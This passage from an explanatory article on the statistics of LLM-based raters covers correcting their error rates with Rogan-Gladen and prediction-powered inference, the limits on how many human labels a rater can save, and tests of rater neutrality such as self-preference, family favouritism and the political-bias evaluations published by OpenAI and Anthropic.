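In practice, developers have to estimate both rates from human labels, and chance errors in the estimates affect the result. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance:

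Variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − S)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + S² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

F is the flagged share among n replies, S is the corrected slanted share, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unslanted and slanted replies with human labels. With 100 labels of each kind:

- Chance in the 1,000 verdicts: 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000 = 0.000188
- Chance in the specificity: 0.70² × 0.09 / 100 = 0.000441
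- Chance in the sensitivity: 0.30² × 0.24 / 100 = 0.000216
- Variance: 0.000845 / 0.50² = 0.0034
- Standard error: 5.8 percentage points

The corrected result is 30%, with a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would be 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between unslanted and slanted replies. Here the split would be about 120 unslanted and 80 slanted, but this barely changes the margin.

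The corrected score's typical error of 5.8 points is slightly larger than the raw score's error of 5 points. The corrected score is still more useful because it comes with a margin of error, which shrinks as the developer adds labels. More labels don't reduce the raw score's error, and nobody can tell how large that error is without labels.

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J, so it becomes very unstable when J is small. In the running example, J is 0.50, which doubles every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of only 0.09 for Mistral Large grading another model's answers to biology questions, which would multiply those errors by more than ten. The confidence interval for J included zero, so the rater may not have been distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all.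 Also in biology, one comparison of two models gave a confident result in the wrong direction because it assumed that the rater's error rates were the same for both.

More labels don't help if they come from the wrong place. The raw user feedback in the running example suggested a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.64, because users mostly reacted to flagged replies. With those rates, the correction gives an impossible result:

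- (0.25 + 0.643 − 1) / (0.882 + 0.643 − 1) = −0.107 / 0.525 = −20%

A rater with a specificity of 0.64 would flag at least 36% of replies. This one flags 25%, so the developer can tell that something is wrong. With other bad feedback, the developer gets no such warning. If users accept half of the rater's wrong verdicts, for example, its sensitivity and specificity after weighting appear to be 0.78 and 0.95, and the corrected share is a plausible 27.5%.

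### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require either rate. The developer averages the rater's verdicts and then adds the average error, as measured on a random sample of replies with human labels:

Estimate = average verdict + average of (human label − verdict) in the labelled sample

Suppose people label 200 random replies, and the sample happens to have the same mix as the full set. The rater misses 24 slanted replies and wrongly flags 14 others, so people find 10 more slanted replies than it does. Those 10 are 5% of the sample, and adding 5% to the rater's score of 25% gives a corrected score of 30%.

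The method also works with scores on a scale. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot. The rater scores each output out of 25 but favours long outputs, and plain writing is shorter, so the raw scores show no measurable effect. After the student has a random sample labelled and applies PPI, the results show that the mode helps, although the rater is as biased as before.

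Correcting a score takes extra work when people label one thing and the score measures another. For a search engine, for example, people might judge single documents, while the score describes the whole list of results for a query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to this case.

Basic PPI can be less precise than using the human labels alone if the rater is poor. A tuned version, called PPI++, fixes this by starting from the human labels and using the rater only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

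Estimate = average human label + λ × (average verdict on all replies − average verdict in the labelled sample)

If λ is 0, the rater has no effect, and if λ is 1, this is basic PPI. In the running example, 72% of flagged replies and 16% of unflagged ones are slanted. The best λ with unlimited verdicts is the difference, 0.56. Suppose 32.5% of the labelled replies are slanted, and the rater flags 30% of the labelled replies but only 25% of all replies. The labelled sample probably contains too many slanted replies, so the estimate is lowered to 32.5 + 0.56 × (25 − 30) = 29.7%.

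The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen replies people would have to label to estimate the slanted share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. It assumes unlimited verdicts and a true share of 30%.

| | Rater from the running example | Rater with both rates at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 320 | 320 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 830 | 90 |
| Basic PPI | 290 | 80 |
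| Tuned PPI | 230 | 70 |

With the weaker rater, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs more than twice as many labels as an estimate that ignores the rater. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the rater's error rates. It ignores how many of the labelled replies were slanted, even though the developer wants to know how common slanted replies are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that basic PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled items are chosen at random.

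Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the items are positive. By their formula, both must exceed 87% when 30% of replies are slanted and 97% when 3% are.

### When the labelled replies differ from the rest

Developers often label a set of replies once and use it for months, while the live traffic changes. They may also include many slanted replies in the set so that they can study the rater's mistakes. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen is the better choice in these cases. It assumes that the rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled set and in live traffic, but the share of slanted replies can differ. Basic PPI assumes that the rater's average error is the same in both, but that error usually changes with the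 share of slanted replies, even if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

In the following table, 30% of the live replies are slanted in every row.

| Labelled replies | Rogan-Gladen | Basic PPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of live replies | 30% | 30% |
| Half slanted, with the same error rates | 30% | 40% |
| 30% slanted, but the slant is easier to detect | 18% | 24% |

In the second row, the rater flags 35% of the labelled replies, while people call 50% slanted. PPI therefore adds 15 points to the live score of 25%, when the correct adjustment is 5. Tuned PPI is even further off, at about 45%, because it starts from the human labels in the unrepresentative set.

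In the third row, the rater catches 60% of slanted replies in the labelled set but only 40% in live traffic, perhaps because the live slant is subtler. It flags 19% of live replies. Both methods now give the wrong answer, and Rogan-Gladen's is further off.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the advantage of Rogan-Gladen in a simulation. They held the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied that of the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but PPI did not. The simulation kept the rater's error rates fixed, so it couldn't test whether they stay fixed in practice.

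They also tried the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With GPT-4.1-mini as the rater, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The researchers split the votes at random into calibration and test sets, so this experiment didn't test a shift either.

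They defend their assumption by arguing that developers normally use the same rater and prompt for both sets. Using the same rater and prompt is necessary but not sufficient, since the rater can still make more errors on some replies than on others. They acknowledge that length and style may matter and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long replies. To do this, the developer needs enough labels in every group and has to know which features matter. Labelling a new random sample of live replies avoids the problem for both methods.

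### The limit on saving labels

How much a rater can reduce the need for human labels depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than tuned PPI. Even with unlimited verdicts, it can make each label worth at most this many:

Maximum gain = 1 / (1 − squared correlation)

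- Squared correlation in the running example: 0.50² × (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.28
- Maximum gain: 1 / (1 − 0.28) = 1.39

At best, 100 human labels plus the rater are worth 139 human labels alone.

A rater can agree with the truth almost all the time and still save no labels. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a rater marks a random 1% of answers as wrong. The rater is right about 98% of the time, and the chatbot's score is right on average. But the developer doesn't know that the score is right, and because the rater's verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, checking it takes as many labels as estimating the error rate without the rater.

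Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when a rater is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if a chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly and the rater is right about at most 99% of the answers, the squared correlation cannot exceed one half, so the maximum gain is two. The theorem requires the rater to be right at least half the time and the labelled items to be a random sample.

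A nearly best case helps show why. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the rater catches all 10 but also fails 10 right answers. The rater is as accurate as the chatbot, but only half of its flags are correct. The squared correlation is 0.495 and the gain is 1.98. Any other mix of 10 rater errors would give a smaller gain. If the task is a yes-or-no question and the evaluated model is right whenever the rater is, the limit falls to 1.125.

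Even when the rater is more accurate than the system, the gain may be small. In the running example, the rater is right 81% of the time and 70% of the chatbot's replies are unslanted, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply, but the gain is only 1.39. If the chatbot improved until only 3% of its replies were slanted, the same rater would be right 89% of the time, below the chatbot's 97%, and the gain would fall to 1.08. The rater therefore has to improve along with the chatbot to keep the gain from shrinking.

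Dorner and colleagues calculated the maximum gain on three public tests:

- On MMLU, it stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the rater, it came close to two for some models but never reached it.
- On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it was below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

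Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to an answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, improved the gain on MMLU, but the gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately also helped in most of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, however, the gain did not reach two in any subject. When those stronger models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in six subjects with one rater and in one subject with the other.

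These are upper limits that assume unlimited verdicts, and the savings in practice have also been modest. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues tried an essentially identical method with the automatic metrics of the time, and it reduced the human data they needed by only about 10%. According to Dorner and colleagues, later studies that used LLM raters rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%, and never by 100%.

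The models in their experiments are out of date, but the theorem doesn't depend on any particular model. The main way around its limit is to choose a task that is easier to judge than to do. A rater that makes half as many errors as the evaluated system could, at best, make each label as useful as four labels without the rater. A rater may well be that accurate when it has a reference answer or has learned from many labelled examples. This seems harder to achieve for political slant, where there is usually no reference answer.

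### Accepting some bias, or testing a threshold

The limit applies to unbiased methods, so a developer may do better by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain the human labels and the rater's verdicts together. It restricts the rater's sensitivity and specificity to plausible ranges calculated from the human labels. This stops the estimates from drifting to extreme values by chance when there are few labels.

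On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot replies, the ranges reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods that treat all items alike. Collecting roughly 10% more labels would have the same effect. Separating the items by the rater's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, the same effect as collecting about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

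If the ranges exclude the true rates, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias while the ranges stay fixed. Specificity matters most when failures are rare. By the researchers' formula, if 3% of replies are slanted, a small mistake in the assumed specificity shifts the estimate about 32 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity. Their mathematical analysis covers only fixed values for the two rates, so the evidence for using ranges taken from the labels comes from experiments.

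Sometimes a developer also needs to know only whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a maximum share of replies that the rater can flag, then lowers that maximum to allow for chance variation in the rater's verdicts and in its estimated error rates. Suppose the developer wants to certify that fewer than 35% of replies are slanted, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a chatbot that fails this standard.

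- Limit in terms of flags: 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 27.5%
- After allowing for chance in 1,000 verdicts: 25.2%
- After also allowing for error rates based on 100 labels of each kind: 22.6%

The rater flags 25% of replies, so the chatbot would pass if the developer knew the rater's error rates exactly. It fails because the developer has to estimate them, even though the chatbot's true rate of 30% meets the standard. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap", and it shrinks as the developer collects more labels. This rater doesn't meet their condition for the method to beat human labels alone, so the developer would do better to ignore it.

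In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test kept false certifications near the intended 5%. It clearly beat a test using only human labels when the rater was good, but tests based on PPI were usually more powerful. Their method has the advantage of reporting the rater's sensitivity and specificity. PPI can give a sound estimate of a chatbot's slant even with a very poor rater, so a good PPI estimate is no evidence that the rater works.

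The 5% guarantee is also slightly weaker than the abstract suggests, because the theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. Developers need to either choose the rater using separate labels or apply a further correction.

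## Testing whether the rater is neutral

### Equal error rates, not equal scores

Neutrality, as defined earlier, requires equal error rates across systems, developers and viewpoints, but not equal average scores. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each slant 300 of their 1,000 replies. The rater catches 60% of the slanted replies from each, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's unslanted replies and 15% of B's.

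| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 35 | 105 |
| Flagged share | 21.5% | 28.5% |
| Agreement with the truth | 84.5% | 77.5% |

B looks 7 points more slanted than A, and the whole difference comes from the rater. This doesn't show in the pooled figures for both chatbots, where agreement is 81%, sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.90, as in the running example. Correcting the scores with those pooled rates doubles the gap, because the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives 23% for A and 37% for B.

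To find the problem, a developer needs human labels for each chatbot separately. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of truly unslanted replies needed from each:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / 0.10² ≈ 140

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference. Since 70% of replies are unslanted, people would have to label about 200 random replies from each chatbot. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 560 unslanted replies from each. Gaps in sensitivity are harder to detect because slanted replies are rarer. Telling a sensitivity of 0.55 from one of 0.65 takes about 375 slanted replies per chatbot, so people would have to label about 1,250 replies from each.

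Someone who wants to certify that a rater is neutral should use an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and then tries to rule out anything bigger. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will usually miss a difference that exists. If the rater's true specificity is 0.90 for both chatbots and the largest acceptable gap is 5 percentage points, an equivalence test needs about 620 unslanted replies from each chatbot for 80% power.

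A rater with equal error rates can still look unfair. Suppose the rater from the running example scores one chatbot that slants 30% of its replies and another that slants 10%. It flags 250 of the first chatbot's 1,000 replies, and 180 of those flags (72%) are right. It flags 150 of the second's 1,000 replies, and only 60 of those flags (40%) are right. The second chatbot's developer could reasonably complain that most of the flags against it are wrong. But when two chatbots slant at different rates, a rater that raises some false alarms can't have both equal error rates and flags that are right equally often. Equal error rates matter more for comparing the chatbots' overall scores, while anyone acting on single flags also needs to know how often they are right.

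### Does a rater favour its own model?

Self-preference is the best-studied failure of neutrality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models compare their own news summaries with others. The models tended to prefer their own, and fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own text also made it prefer that text more. But a model should prefer its own summaries when they are better, so later researchers have tried to separate deserved preference from bias.

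*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The models that were better at solving the tasks were also better raters, and they preferred their own answers more. That preference was mostly justified. In maths pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver, was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

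Qwen2.5-72B did much worse when its own maths answer was wrong and the other model's was right, choosing its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 1,000 pairs, and the rater's own answer is right in 950 of them. If the rater chooses its own answer in all 950 and in 43 of the other 50, it is right in 96% of the cases where it chooses its own answer, even though it chooses the other model's right answer in only 7 of those 50 pairs.

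But a rater that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from anybody. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the rater had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and had it repeat the comparison. They counted only the extra preference for its own wrong answer as self-preference.

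Most of the apparent bias disappeared. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. In the reproduction of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the reference labels came from the same model family as the raters.)

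The 10.4% is an average, and the models differed widely. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 23 points, and Qwen2.5-72B did so by 19 points. Several smaller models showed no such preference or favoured other models' wrong answers. The estimates for the largest models are fairly rough because those models gave the researchers only 50 to 60 wrong answers to use, but they matter because developers tend to choose large models as raters.

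A rater can also fail to be neutral without showing self-preference in Roytburg and colleagues' sense. Suppose it accepts 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't solve and 10% of wrong answers to questions it can, whichever model wrote them. Its own model's wrong answers all fall in the first group, so it accepts 60% of them. If another chatbot's wrong answers are split evenly between the groups, it accepts only 35% of those. Its own model gets an advantage even though the rater's judgments don't depend on which model wrote the answer. The control helps explain why a rater errs, but a fair comparison of the two systems still requires the rater's error rates on each system's answers.

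For open-ended answers, human scores can serve as the control. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people score each one. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

Rater's score = rater's usual leniency + slope × human score + self-bias (own answers only) + family bias (relatives' answers only)

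In the illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. When people score two answers 0.5 each, the rater gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had negative self-bias.

The human scores were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, although all three people gave the same score 81% of the time. This noise makes a regression correct too little for quality, so strong models appear to overrate their own answers and weak models appear to underrate theirs. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B would fit this explanation, but the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model, would not.

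### Favour towards related models

A rater that never scores its own outputs may still favour those of other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open-weight models that are now several generations old. One model from each family compared answers from all four families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. No rater saw its own answers.

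Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by holding the family being scored fixed and comparing different raters' support for it. A rater's support for a family is the share of comparisons that family wins, with ties counting half. Comparing a rater's support for its own family with its support for the others would mostly measure which family writes better answers.

| Family | Support from its own rater | Support from the other raters | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
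| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi raters favour their own families equally, but the obvious measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen's answers are stronger. The average corrected advantage is 6.7 points. For scale, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, was 1.09 points.

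The effect also remained on the 248 pairs where Awuni and colleagues could control for human judgments of quality. Those judgments were only moderately reliable (kappa 0.48 between the two annotators), so the control could have missed some real difference in quality.

Familiarity may explain part of the favouritism. On average, the rater gave each word fragment in a relative's answer about twice the probability it gave one in an unrelated model's answer. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although the study can't show that familiarity caused the favouritism. The raters reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Awuni and colleagues counted those reversals as ties, which removes simple position bias but may also hide some favouritism.

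Two models can be similar even if they come from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. Raters gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for how good those models were. We would expect this from the correlated errors discussed earlier.

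A rater can also be related to a chatbot through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on text written by one model, then used that model or a related one as the rater. The rater favoured the chatbots that had learned from it. A developer who checks only the models' names would miss this connection.

Raters can inherit favouritism in the same way. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4. They used the resulting raters to compare GPT-4's answers with those of other models on MT-Bench. People preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while the raters preferred it about 75% of the time with either of two training sets. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which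 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same verdict, the raters' figure fell to 68.6% with one training set but stayed at 75.9% with the other, so GPT-4's written explanations probably carry some of the bias.

An ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the more biased rater. On the full MT-Bench data, raters taught by GPT-4 matched people more often than raters taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo (70.0% against 69.5% with one training set, and 73.4% against 68.1% with the other). On a test where GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer, the raters taught by GPT-4 did worse (18.2% against 26.9%, and 25.3% against 31.4%).

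### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

For political neutrality, the sources to compare are viewpoints. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative question. The rater, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults in each reply:

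- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

It then gives an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

OpenAI checked the rater against reference responses that it had written to illustrate objectivity. It had used the same responses throughout its work on the rater's instructions, so they couldn't provide an independent test. OpenAI's account gives no figure for the rater's agreement with people. The rater, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the evaluated systems.

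The rater scored the chatbots' replies to charged liberal prompts as more biased than their replies to charged conservative ones. The chatbots may in fact be more biased in those replies, but the liberal prompts may have been more provocative, or the rater may have been stricter about replies to them. The rater's error rates for each side would help separate these explanations.

OpenAI also ran the test on real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies show signs of political bias. The rater must therefore raise very few false alarms, since even a rater with 99.9% specificity would flag about ten times as many replies. But it could still be missing most of the biased replies. If it caught one in ten and raised no false alarms, the estimate would be 0.01% when the true figure was 0.1%.

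Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The rater, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two replies and rates whether the chatbot helped equally well with both requests. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other has a few bullet points, the pair scores badly. Separate scores measure refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views.

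| Chatbot | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

With paired prompts, nobody has to decide what a perfectly balanced essay looks like, but the rater still has to judge whether two arguments are equally good. If it overrates left-wing arguments, it may rate a left-wing essay and a stronger right-wing one as equally good.

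Anthropic checked its rater, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models score a subsample. On even-handedness, it agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. That seems right, but consistent raters can still be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its rater agreed with the humans. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because much of that agreement could be chance. The six chatbots averaged about 90% for even-handedness, and two raters that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. Agreement of 92% would then correspond to a kappa, which corrects for chance, of about 0.56.

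The disagreements were uneven as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the two raters on 250 prompts and finds the biggest gap on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply politely avoided the request, while Claude failed it. The instructions were the same, but the raters weighed them differently, so how biased Llama 4 looks depends partly on which company's model does the scoring. (A laboratory that grades its own chatbots also has an obvious interest in the result, which the section on conflicts of interest covers.)

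Later evaluations have defined the sides differently and used different judges. *Polistemics* (2026) compares how well chatbots handle the positions of individual parties in Germany and the Netherlands. When the chatbots had good information, the scores for German parties were all between 94% and 99%. The gaps were larger with imperfect information, and in one condition Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below those for the other parties. A single comparison of left and right could hide this gap by averaging Die Linke's score with those of other left-wing parties.

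Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used human raters instead of an automated one. They collected 208,152 ratings of AI replies on 20 divisive issues from 7,434 people in the United States. They first narrowed the replies to those where no other reply would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then defined the ideal as the one with the most equal approval. By this standard, a reply approved of by 65% of one side and 63% of the other is better than one approved of by 50% of each, even though the second is perfectly balanced. Replies with a short paragraph from each side's perspective did best most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. The default replies of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals, while Grok's did not lean that way overall.

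Stray and colleagues criticise the laboratories' tests for considering only a liberal-conservative divide and lacking human evaluations. They also call the tests proprietary, which is unfair to Anthropic, since it published its prompts and its instructions to the rater.

### Testing the rater's own politics

A developer can also test the rater with mirrored text. For example, they can write a slanted reply, swap the parties and positions while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the rater judges both versions equally severely. This requires no human labels beyond a check that the two versions are equivalent. Germani and Spitale's experiment with attributed authors used the same principle. *Poli-Bias* instead hid the names of the countries in a subset of its replies and had both raters score them again. The scores changed only slightly, so the names probably did little to bias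 the raters.

Mirroring works well when only the names change. It is harder with real political arguments, because a claim about one party's record may be true while the mirrored claim about the other is false. A rater may then be right to treat them differently.

A rater can also pass by failing to distinguish between replies. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a similar problem when they tried to stop raters from favoring answers with citations. They gave raters pairs of answers with the same content, one with citations added, and GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Telling the raters to ignore citations suppressed the bias, but the stricter instructions also led them to declare ties when human annotators had confirmed that one answer was better reasoned. The raters still did well when one answer was plainly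 wrong, so a test with only easy cases would have missed the problem. Telling a rater to be politically balanced could have the same side effect, so a developer should check that the rater still catches replies that people on both sides call slanted.

Comparing a rater with other models misses any bias they all share, and it can also make a neutral rater look biased. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) scores a chatbot by how far its answers differ from those of other chatbots. If all the others leaned left, a balanced chatbot would be rated the most biased, and so would a balanced rater on a panel of left-leaning ones.

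Human ratings of slant are better evidence if the analysis looks at each side separately. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models scored 250 news segments for partisanship, and their scores explained 75% to 84% of the variation in human scores. The closed models matched people about equally well, despite earlier reports that their politics differ. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker correlation of 0.626 between a panel of raters and three human volunteers on 100 chatbot replies. This sample was chosen because the raters disagreed most on that kind of reply.

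A correlation with people's ratings can't show that a rater is neutral. Shifting all of the rater's scores one point to the right would leave the correlation unchanged. The rater could also be accurate on left-wing replies and inaccurate on right-wing ones and still have a high overall correlation. The developer needs left-wing and right-wing replies, labelled by people with different politics, and a separate error rate for each kind of reply.

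### When most users lean one way

Tuning on user feedback can make a neutral rater biased if most of its users lean the same way politically. Suppose 150 of the 300 slanted replies in the running example lean left and 150 lean right. The rater catches 90 of each and misses 60 of each, so it is equally sensitive to both.

Now suppose that 80% of users are left-wing and 20% are right-wing, and that one random user sees each reply. When the rater misses a slant, the user reports the miss 80% of the time if the slant is against their side and 20% of the time if it favours their side.

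- Missed left-leaning replies that users report: 60 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 19
- Missed right-leaning replies that users report: 60 × (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 41

The developer tunes a new version that catches every reported miss and changes nothing else. Its sensitivity rises to 0.73 for left-leaning slant and 0.87 for right-leaning slant. Overall sensitivity improves from 0.60 to 0.80, so a pooled test would show a clear success. But if one chatbot slants 30% of its replies to the left and another slants 30% to the right, the new rater will flag 29% of the first chatbot's replies and 33% of the second's.

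The feedback would also mislead the developer about neutrality. The original rater was neutral, but it received twice as many complaints about missed right-leaning replies as about left-leaning ones. The new rater misses 41 left-leaning replies and 19 right-leaning ones. If new users see those replies and react in the same way, they will report about 13 of each, so the complaints will be balanced even though the rater is now biased.

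Counting each right-wing user's report four times would fix this example, because both groups would then have equal influence and the developer would correct 30 misses of each kind. But developers often don't know their users' politics, and may have good reasons not to ask. Weighting a small minority heavily would also magnify the effect of chance.

### Credit for agreement across camps

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with one-sided groups of users without asking anyone about their politics. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

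Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original method in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's name when X was still Twitter. It predicts each rating with a factor model:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

("Rater" in this formula means a human contributor.) A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. It infers the viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without anyone labelling them, and on American politics they tend to line up with left and right. If only one camp likes a note, the last term can explain its good ratings, so the note gets little credit for helpfulness. The fitting procedure encourages this by penalising large values of helpfulness and leniency more than large viewpoint values. In the published version, a note generally needed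 a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to be shown.

A developer could use the same model for proposed corrections to a rater's verdicts. Suppose 80 left-wing users and 20 right-wing users vote on two corrections. To keep the arithmetic simple, viewpoints are −1 or +1, the overall average and everyone's leniency are zero, and there is no penalty.

| | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
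| Left-wing users who agree | 90% | 70% |
| Right-wing users who agree | 10% | 70% |
| All users who agree | 74% | 70% |
| Credit in the factor model | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Correction 1 wins a simple vote because left-wing users outnumber right-wing ones. The model fits the votes on Correction 1 as 0.50 + 0.40 for left-wing users and 0.50 − 0.40 for right-wing users, where 0.40 is the viewpoint term. For Correction 2 the viewpoint term is zero, so its score stays at 0.70. The size of each camp doesn't change the model's scores here, although a very small camp would make the estimates unreliable.

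There is some evidence that the method works for notes. Wojcik and colleagues found in a survey experiment that the notes it selected did better than notes chosen by simpler averages. They also found that people on Twitter who saw the selected notes were less likely to share the annotated posts. In a *JAMA* study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) judged about 97% of a sample of displayed notes to be accurate. These results concern notes that passed the test, but most proposed notes never get enough support from both camps to appear, and some of those are also accurate.

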